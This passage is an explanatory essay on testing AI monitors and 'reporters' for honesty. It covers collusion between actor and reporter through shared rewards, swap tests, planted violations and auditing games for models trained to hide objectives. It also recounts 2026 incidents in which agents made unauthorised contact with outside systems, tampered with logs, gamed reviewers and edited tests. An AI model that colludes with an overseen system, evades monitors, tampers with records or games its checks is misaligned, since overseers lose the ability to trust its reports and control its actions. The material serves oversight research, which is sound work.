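Most of the improvement came from training the solver. The researchers paired early and late versions of the two models and measured the value of each combination. With both untrained, it was −0.053. Training only the auditor raised it to 0.085, training only the solver raised it to 0.176, and training both raised it to 0.213. Once the solver was trained, training the auditor added less than 0.04. This result is useful to someone who wants a better coding agent, but it is weak evidence that the method produces a better reporter.

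In a further test, 40 long rounds worked better than 80 medium ones, and 160 short ones worked worst, probably because the models need time to adapt before the controller can tell whether a set of rewards is any good. The controller also had an advantage that most overseers lack, because every problem came with tests that showed whether the program was correct. For an instruction such as "stay within what the customer asked for", the overseer would have to rely on audits and planted violations, which would make its estimates noisier.

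### Side deals between actor and reporter

In the solver-auditor game, each system's training depends only on its own reward. Suppose developers instead trained both systems on the sum of the two rewards. With the example numbers, the total reward is 0.4 higher for an unaudited violation than for compliance. The total is therefore highest when the actor always breaks the instruction and the reporter never audits.

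Raising the catch reward to 11.5 would make another joint strategy even more rewarding. The actor could commit a violation for the reporter to catch, which would earn the pair 11.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 − 2 = 9.8 more than an unaudited episode in which the actor complies. To remove the gain from such staged catches, the developer would have to set the actor's penalty *D* to at least *c* − *k* + *g*, or 11.8. Large penalties are therefore useful even though they don't raise compliance in the equilibrium of the basic game.

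The economist Jean Tirole analysed deals of this kind between people in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1986. He describes a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who correspond to the overseer, the reporter and the actor. In one example, a worker makes parts, and a supervisor examines a sample and reports how many are faulty.

If the principal can see every payment, it can base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report and pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying. This fails if the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. If an honest report would cost the worker 100 dollars, the worker could offer the supervisor 50 dollars to report no faulty parts, and both would be better off. In Tirole's example, where the principal sees only that the parts arrived, side payments make the supervisor useless.

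A shared reward has the same effect as a side payment between the actor and the reporter, even though they have no money to exchange and neither has to propose a deal. Developers might accidentally create a shared reward by training a single model for both roles on the sum of its rewards, or by keeping whichever pair of models gets the most work approved. A reporter's reward therefore should not rise when the actor's does.

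Tirole's fixed wage works less well for training a reporter, because his basic model takes the supervisor's effort as given. A constant reward, like Bob's flat wage for checking the till, gives a reporter no reason to read the record, so the overseer still needs audits or planted violations.

A supervisor can also collude without lying about what it found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A reporter that has read nothing can truthfully report that it found no violation. Checking its statements for falsehoods would not reveal that it read nothing, but planting violations to see whether it reports them would.

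Tirole also describes an exception. Side deals do no harm if the principal can measure the true outcome in money, and the supervisor bears all gains and losses from it and doesn't mind the risk. For the billing program, a company could reward both AI systems for how many invoices turned out to be correct a month later. Covering up a bad edit would then gain them nothing. A shared reward is therefore most dangerous when it depends on reports or approval. But an overseer who can measure the true outcome this easily has much less need of a reporter.

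Long relationships make side deals easier to sustain. Tirole gives this as a reason why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer could similarly pair each reporter with a different actor in every episode and build the two from different base models.

### Rewards that depend on another system's action

Two systems that make a side deal share too many interests, so an overseer could make two systems compete instead. The simplest way to do this is to penalise them for disagreeing, but both might then choose the same fixed action.

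Suppose two reporters estimate θ, the number of a customer's five requests that an agent carried out. The first reporter's training has made it prefer an estimate that is 1 too high, and the second prefers one that is 2 too low. Each loses the square of the distance between its estimate and the one it prefers. The overseer adds a penalty of 10 for each unit by which their estimates differ.

Both reporters could then answer 2 every time. If the true number is 5, the first reporter would prefer to answer 6. Moving from 2 to 3 would reduce its loss from 16 to 9, a gain of 7, but the disagreement would add a penalty of 10. The second reporter faces the same trade-off when the true number is 0. Neither gains by changing its answer alone, so this is a degenerate reporting equilibrium.

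Penalizing the squared disagreement removes this equilibrium but leaves the estimates wrong. If the overseer penalizes both reporters by 4.5 times the squared disagreement, the first reporter's estimate ends up 0.35 too low and the second's 0.65 too low. The two estimates nearly agree, but each is off by close to the average of the reporters' biases.

Bergemann and colleagues correct this with *coupled rewards*. The overseer doesn't know either bias but does know how they are related, for instance that the second is always twice as large as the first and in the opposite direction. In that case, their formulas multiply the squared disagreement by

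1/(3*η*) − 1/2 for the first reporter and 2/(3*η*) − 1/2 for the second,

where *η* is a small number that the overseer chooses. With *η* = 0.1, these factors are about 2.8 and 6.2. The first reporter's estimate is then 0.15 too high and the second's 0.15 too low. They disagree by 0.3, exactly as much as with equal penalties, but their errors are much smaller.

At the equilibrium, the disagreement divided by *η* equals the difference between the two biases. Together with the known relation, this is enough to calculate both biases, so the reward formula can cancel them without anyone asking the reporters. A smaller *η* brings both estimates closer to the truth, but *η* can't be zero because the formula needs some disagreement.

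This result depends heavily on the assumed biases. If the second reporter's bias were −1 instead of −2, the same rewards would leave the estimates 0.43 and 0.23 too high. If both reporters had a bias of 1, they would never disagree, and both estimates would stay exactly 1 too high. Two copies of the same model could easily share a bias in this way. Bergemann and colleagues prove their result only for biases that pull in opposite directions along a known curve, and they leave the design of coupled rewards for less orderly biases as an open problem.

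### Three powers for a weak monitor

Besides reporting, a reporter might approve or reject the actor's work, restrict what the actor may do, or set the actor's reward. Bergemann and colleagues compare these powers in the model where a monitor with bias *w* knows the actor's bias *b* but not the right action θ.

Suppose an agent sets a purchasing budget. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, and the agent spends θ + *b*, where *b* is how much it tends to overspend. The monitor can tell *b* from the agent's written reasoning, but it can't work out θ. The human's loss is the square of the error, with the error measured in millions of dollars.

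- With the power of *approval*, the monitor either lets the agent act freely or imposes a budget of 1/2. The fixed budget has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, and the agent's own choice has a loss of *b*². A monitor without any bias should therefore approve if *b*² is at most 1/12, which means a bias of no more than about 0.29 either way.

- With *permission sets*, the monitor decides which amounts the agent may choose. If *b* is between 0 and 1/2, the best rule for an unbiased monitor is a cap at 1 − *b*. An agent that overspends by 0.2 may then spend up to 0.8. The cap doesn't correct small purchases, but it prevents overspending on the largest.

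- With *reward design*, the monitor can subtract 2*b* from the agent's reward for every million spent. This cancels the bias exactly, and the agent spends θ.

The table gives the human's average loss when the monitor has no bias.

| Agent's bias | Approval | Permission sets | Reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 (monitor approves) | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 (monitor rejects) | 0.054 | 0 |
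| 0.6 | 0.083 (monitor rejects) | 0.083 | 0 |

An unbiased monitor should have as much power as possible, but a biased one also uses additional power for its own ends. Suppose the monitor prefers to overspend by 0.1, and the agent has a bias of 0.3 in some episodes and none in the others. A monitor that designs the rewards makes the agent overspend by 0.1 every time, for a loss of 0.01. A monitor that can only approve lets every budget through, for a loss of zero when the agent is unbiased and 0.09 when it is biased.

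According to the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues, approval is best for the human if the agent is biased in fewer than about 9% of episodes, permission sets are best between 9% and 12%, and reward design is best above 12%. An overseer with a mostly reliable agent and a slightly biased monitor should therefore give the monitor less power, even though more power would give the monitor a higher payoff.

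### A menu of rewards for the monitor

The overseer can also let the monitor choose from a menu of rewards designed so that the monitor's bias no longer matters. The monitor picks an item by stating the agent's bias. As before, each item subtracts twice the stated bias for every million spent, for amounts between 0 and 1 million. Each item also offers the agent two extreme amounts, such as 1.8 million or −0.8 million, with rewards set so that the agent chooses one only if the monitor has misstated the bias.

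Suppose the agent's true bias is 0.3, and the monitor again prefers to overspend by 0.1. If the monitor states 0.3, the agent spends the right amount, and the monitor's loss is 0.01. If it states 0.2, the agent overspends by 0.1 whenever the right amount is below 0.9, as the monitor prefers. But when the right amount is above 0.9, the agent spends 1.8 million. The monitor's average loss rises to about 0.056, so it does better by telling the truth.

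The overseer only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias, because the extreme amounts can be far enough away to deter any monitor within that limit. For biases of up to 0.1, Bergemann and colleagues require the upper extreme to be above about 1.56 million. They prove that the monitor then always does best by stating the agent's true bias, and that the agent spends the right amount.

This result is elegant, but the menu would be risky to use because an honest mistake by the monitor also triggers the extreme amounts. If the monitor's estimate of the agent's bias is off by 0.05, the agent chooses an extreme amount in 5% of episodes, and the human's average loss is about 0.036. If the same monitor could set any reward, its bias and its mistake together would cause an average loss of only about 0.0125. The proof assumes that the monitor knows the agent's bias exactly, which would be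 hard for a model weaker than the one it watches.

The scheme also requires the monitor to have a stake in what the agent does. A monitor rewarded only for accuracy would lose no reward when the agent spends 1.8 million.

The model covers a single decision, but an agent in use makes many, and the overseer can respond to each one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to repeated decisions. The overseer can then use future permissions as a reward. For example, a coding agent that has left the test file alone for a month might get access to more of the system, and lose that access after a violation.

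Tian also finds that if an agent's actions stay hidden, knowing its private characteristics, including its aims and abilities, is generally not enough to get the best result. So even if a monitor could read the agent's bias perfectly, as in the budget example, someone would still need to check what the agent did.

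## Testing a reporter before relying on it

A reporter's everyday reports can look much the same whether it has learned to read the action record or to repeat the instructions. A developer can find out which it has learned by changing one of these inputs while keeping the other fixed. These *swap tests* don't require knowing how the reporter was trained, so a company can also run them on a reporter it has bought.

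### Swapping the instructions and the record

In an *instruction swap*, the developer shows the reporter the same action record twice, with different instructions. For example, one record shows that the coding agent changed the expected total to 10.74. The developer pairs it once with the real instruction not to edit the test file, and once with an invented instruction to change the expected total and leave the program alone. In a *record swap*, the developer keeps the real instruction and replaces the record with one in which the agent corrected the rounding.

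| Instructions | Action record | Truthful reporter | Repeating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the test without editing the test file | Agent changed the expected total | "Changed the expected total. Did not comply." | "Fixed the test without editing the test file. Complied." |
| Change the expected total and leave the program alone | Agent changed the expected total | "Changed the expected total. Complied." | "Changed the expected total and left the program alone. Complied." |
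| Fix the test without editing the test file | Agent corrected the rounding | "Corrected the rounding. Complied." | "Fixed the test without editing the test file. Complied." |

In the instruction swap (first two rows), the truthful reporter changes only its verdict, while the repeating reporter changes only its account. In the record swap (first and last rows), the truthful reporter changes both its account and its verdict, while the repeating reporter sends the same text both times.

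A developer should run both tests. A reporter that sends "Edited one file, and all tests pass" for every episode gives the same account when the instructions change, so only the record swap exposes it. Another reporter might notice every change to the record but describe the same edit as a correction or as tampering, depending on the instructions, which only the instruction swap exposes.

The developer has to delete or rewrite any message that conflicts with the invented instruction, such as one in which the agent wrote that it would leave the test file alone. To keep the later entries of a swapped record consistent, Mohammadi changed one step of a correct run at the simulated customer-support desk and reran the rest. Even then, in 75 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent paid out the wrong refund but stated the correct amount in its final reply, which gave the judge an extra clue.

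A language model can also give different answers to the same input. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the judge received 200 pairs of identical inputs and gave different verdicts within one pair. The developer should therefore run the reporter twice on some unchanged inputs to learn how much its reports vary by chance.

For record swaps, Mohammadi recommends measuring

share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged.

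A perfect reporter scores 1, while one that always gives the same verdict or accuses at random scores 0. The judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of all faulty runs, but its paired score was only 0.16. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters saw every step and flagged 99% of faulty runs, but its paired score was about zero because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the test. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so a report can contain some information even when its verdict is uninformative.

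Developers can vary the kind of damage too. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines nine ways of damaging a correct record, such as removing a reasoning step. It warns that AI judges may overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a wrong value passed to a real tool.

A human simulator, which reports what the overseer would have concluded, passes both swap tests if the overseer would have noticed the difference. The developer needs a difference that people overlook to expose it. For the template trick, they could change the one line that rebuilds the test file, so that the script only tidies templates. A reporter will change its verdict only if it tracks what the script does. But the developer can build this test only for tricks they already know.

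### Accuracy, recall and precision

If 1% of episodes contain a violation, a repeating reporter is right 99% of the time but catches no violations. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes for a second reporter, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses the agent in 2% of compliant episodes.

| | Violation | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "did not comply" | 90 | 198 | 288 |
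| Reports "complied" | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

It is right in 9,792 episodes, or 97.9%, so a developer who ranked the two reporters by accuracy would choose the one that never reads the record.

Two other measures avoid this mistake. *Recall* is the share of violations that the reporter catches, which is 90% here and zero for the repeating reporter. *Precision* is the share of its accusations that are true, which is 90/288 here, or about 31%.

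The reporter is useful even with a precision of 31%. The developer reads 288 records instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 violations. Among the episodes reported as compliant, about 0.1% contain a violation, compared with 1% overall. Raising precision to 50% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.9%, and raising it to 90% would require cutting the rate to 0.1%.

Precision falls quickly as violations become rarer. With one violation in 1,000 episodes, the same reporter's precision is about 4%. Küsters makes a similar point in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that being able to detect a problem in one agent's record is different from raising usable alerts across millions of records. In a million episodes with 100 violations, this reporter would catch 90 and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

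Precision in a test also depends on how many violations the designers put in. If half the test episodes contain violations, this reporter's precision is 98%. Developers should therefore measure recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision for the rate of violations they expect in use.

### How many planted violations are enough

To measure recall, the developer needs violations that they know about. They can plant some, as they may have done to train the reporter, but the ones used in the test must be new.

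Suppose the reporter catches all 300 planted violations. If it really misses a share *m* of such violations, the chance of seeing no miss in the test is

(1 − *m*)^300.

A reporter with a miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 planted violations, and one with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. If the reporter catches all 300, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in *n* tests, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted violations. One miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

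The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised none in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, by a slightly stricter convention than the 3/*n* rule. The judge's precision would be 100% at the measured rates, but it could be as low as 55% if 5% of runs were faulty, and as low as 19% if 1% were. Showing that a reporter with 90% recall has at least 50% precision when 1% of episodes contain violations takes about 330 compliant episodes without a false alarm. The developer also has to audit those episodes to confirm that they are compliant.

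These limits hold only for violations of the kinds planted. In 50 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent's reply to the customer contained one of four invented promises that the designer had written. The judge that checked every step caught the promise involving a voucher in all 8 runs that contained it, so a test that planted only that promise would have measured perfect recall. The judge caught the other three promises in only 1 of the 42 runs that contained them.

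Running the reporter several times on the same violation doesn't add much either. Mohammadi ran the judge three times on each record and took a majority vote. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42, no run had flagged the record. Three runs on each of 100 planted violations are therefore much weaker evidence than one run on each of 300.

### Reports taken from the input text

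Some reporters describe a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Such a report could reveal what an actor knew about its own action, even if the action record leaves that out. But activations also contain much of the text the model has just read, so the reporter can recover that text and answer from it, just as a repeating reporter answers from the instructions.

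Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two existing methods for describing a model's activations convey anything beyond the text the model was given. They used models with 8 billion parameters and asked simple questions, such as which currency a country uses. They then compared the answers with those of an ordinary model that saw only the original text. With one family of models, the better method answered 64% of questions correctly, the same share as the text-only model. With another, it answered 61% correctly and the text-only model 68%. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond the text.

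They then trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, including their tastes. The describing model had never seen these biographies, and neither method got a single answer right. In the reverse test, only the describing model had learned about the invented people, so a faithful description of the other model's activations should have contained none of those facts. Yet 12% to 50% of the answers matched the facts, depending on the method and the question. Guessing explains some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but Li and colleagues conclude that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's own knowledge.

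Newer methods do better. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers also used invented people, and the input text contained only a person's name. The oracles beat an older method, so they extracted at least some information that was not in the text. In one case, they answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. A developer could hardly rely on a reporter whose accuracy depends so much on the form of the question.

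Other weaknesses make these oracles hard to test. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that current oracles make things up and give vague answers. Their improved training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answers don't show how certain it is, and cites a finding that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check.

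Training a reporter further on the model it will watch may make it worse at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word. Oracles trained further on such a model's activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading it.

The text-only comparison also works for reporters that read action records. The developer gives another model the instructions without the record and asks it for a report. If that model's reports score as well as the reporter's, the test can't show whether the reporter reads the record.

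### Reports taken from the agent's own account

A reporter may also repeat the agent's description of its work. One of the invented promises in Mohammadi's test was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 92%. In 39 of the 41 invented promises that it missed, the judge's explanation discussed the agent's reply, so it had not simply overlooked the replies. In 11, it named the invented sentence and accepted it.

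The judge also did worse on faults that arose naturally. Mohammadi had a language model work at the support desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The judge caught 6 of them, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read as if it had solved the problem. None of the planted early stops had such a reply. The numbers are small, and the same model acted as agent and judge, which may have made the replies more convincing to the judge.

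A third kind of swap can test for this. The developer keeps the instructions and the agent's actions the same but replaces the agent's closing message, "I left the test file alone", with a neutral one. The reporter's verdict should not change.

Training can also lead an agent to address its evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and a related habit. A developer can add such notes to some test records to see whether they influence the reporter.

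### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team gives a model a hidden fault and other teams try to find it. As with a planted violation, the designers know the right answer, but the auditors report on a whole model instead of a single episode.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when this was bad for the user. They first used invented documents to teach it that reward models have 52 particular biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than just a list of habits. They also trained it to keep the objective hidden.

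Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. An answer counted as correct if the team identified the cause and more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Hours of work until the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Training data, and in practice only conversations with the model | 10 | Found the objective |
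| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | Failed |

Access to the training data seems to have mattered most, since the third team never used the model's internals. Marks and colleagues caution that the data contained explicit descriptions of the biases, which may have made the game too easy for the teams that could search it. Four teams with different skills are also too few for a firm comparison of methods.

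The fourth team's result is a reason to be cautious about reports that find nothing. The team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, although the model could list all 52 biases when asked the right question. If nobody had known the answer, 70 hours of unsuccessful searching might have looked like evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor's job to an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if another AI judged at least one guess correct.

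| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that generates many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

These rates make the agent look more accurate than it is, because a successful run can contain nine wrong guesses. They also measure only recall. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. A developer who wanted to rely on such an agent would also have to run it on unaltered models.

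The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had created the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded about 87% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training, the tool gave almost no advantage over conversation alone. A developer who plants violations in only one way could be misled just as badly about how well the reporter works. Besides editing finished records, the developer could instruct an agent to break a rule, or collect natural violations from an older, less reliable agent.

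Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't pick out the relevant results, or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. The developer therefore has to test the complete reporter, not just its parts.

### What monitors caught and missed in 2026

Developers' reports from 2026 show how some monitors performed outside designed tests, but the companies are describing their own systems and publish few figures.

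OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

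The replay result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so it shows little about how they would handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. It has seen no serious evasion since restoring access, but this is weaker evidence than it seems if the monitor is the main way of noticing evasion.

Warning signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared weeks earlier, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show.

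| Date (2026) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | Staff repaired the affected service, and evaluations resumed |
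| July 19 | A monitoring alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The tool worked on June 27, but no one stopped the agents in response to its alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

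OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The models in these evaluations were running with reduced safeguards, so this claim is hypothetical. OpenAI later used what the investigation had uncovered to improve its monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour. When it applied the improved monitor to old records, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one training run.

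The records may also be unreliable. Greenblatt's investigation found that agents tried to tamper with logs. A reporter can pass every swap test and still be wrong if somebody has altered the record, so the overseer needs a copy that the agent can't change.

Anthropic found gaps in coverage after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic says its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

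Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flawed training tasks, such as those a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers were also a weak point, because they dismissed some correct flags as false positives and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were also appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks in that time.

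Wrong dismissals are unsurprising if most alarms are false, as they would be at a precision of 31%. The developer should therefore measure detection for the whole process:

share of episodes monitored × recall × share of true alarms that people act on.

If a reporter monitors 90% of episodes and flags 90% of the violations in them, and the people who handle its alarms act on 80% of the true ones, the process stops only about 65% of violations. The best way to measure this percentage is to send planted violations through the whole process without telling those people which ones are planted.

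### Signs of decline and when to retest

Tracking the share of episodes that a reporter flags takes no extra work. The reporter in the earlier example flags about 288 episodes in 10,000. If it flags only 150 of the next 10,000, a more reliable agent can't fully explain the drop, because the reporter's usual false alarms alone would come to about 200. Either the reporter or the episodes have probably changed.

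A loss of recall alone is harder to see. If recall fell from 90% to 50%, the number of flags would fall only from 288 to about 248, which a developer could mistake for chance. Planted violations would reveal the loss much sooner. If the developer plants 20 a week and investigates whenever the reporter misses six or more, a reporter with 90% recall would trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks, and one with 50% recall in about 98%. But a small decline to 80% would trigger one in only about 20% of weeks, so the developer should also add up the results over several weeks.

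The wording of reports can also be a warning sign. Reports suggest repetition if they increasingly resemble the instructions or cite only a few routine entries, such as the final test run. Caveats are another sign. The model that left notes for reviewers also piled on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. If a reporter adds "the agent may not have fully complied" to every report, nobody can accuse it of missing a violation, but the caveat gives readers no information.

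A reporter should be tested again whenever its prompt changes. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only whether the reply was sound, the judge caught 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool, instead of all 50.

Even an update to the software that runs the model can change a judge's verdicts. With a newer version of the software, the judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 20% and 26% of the faults it could only guess at, instead of between 34% and 76%. The judge that checked every step changed only 8 of its 400 verdicts.

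Further training of the reporter is another reason to retest it, and so is a new actor, especially one that works for longer or on different tasks, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. After an incident, the developer can add variations of it to the planted violations, but should keep some of these variations out of training. Otherwise the next test may only show that the reporter recognises examples it has already seen.
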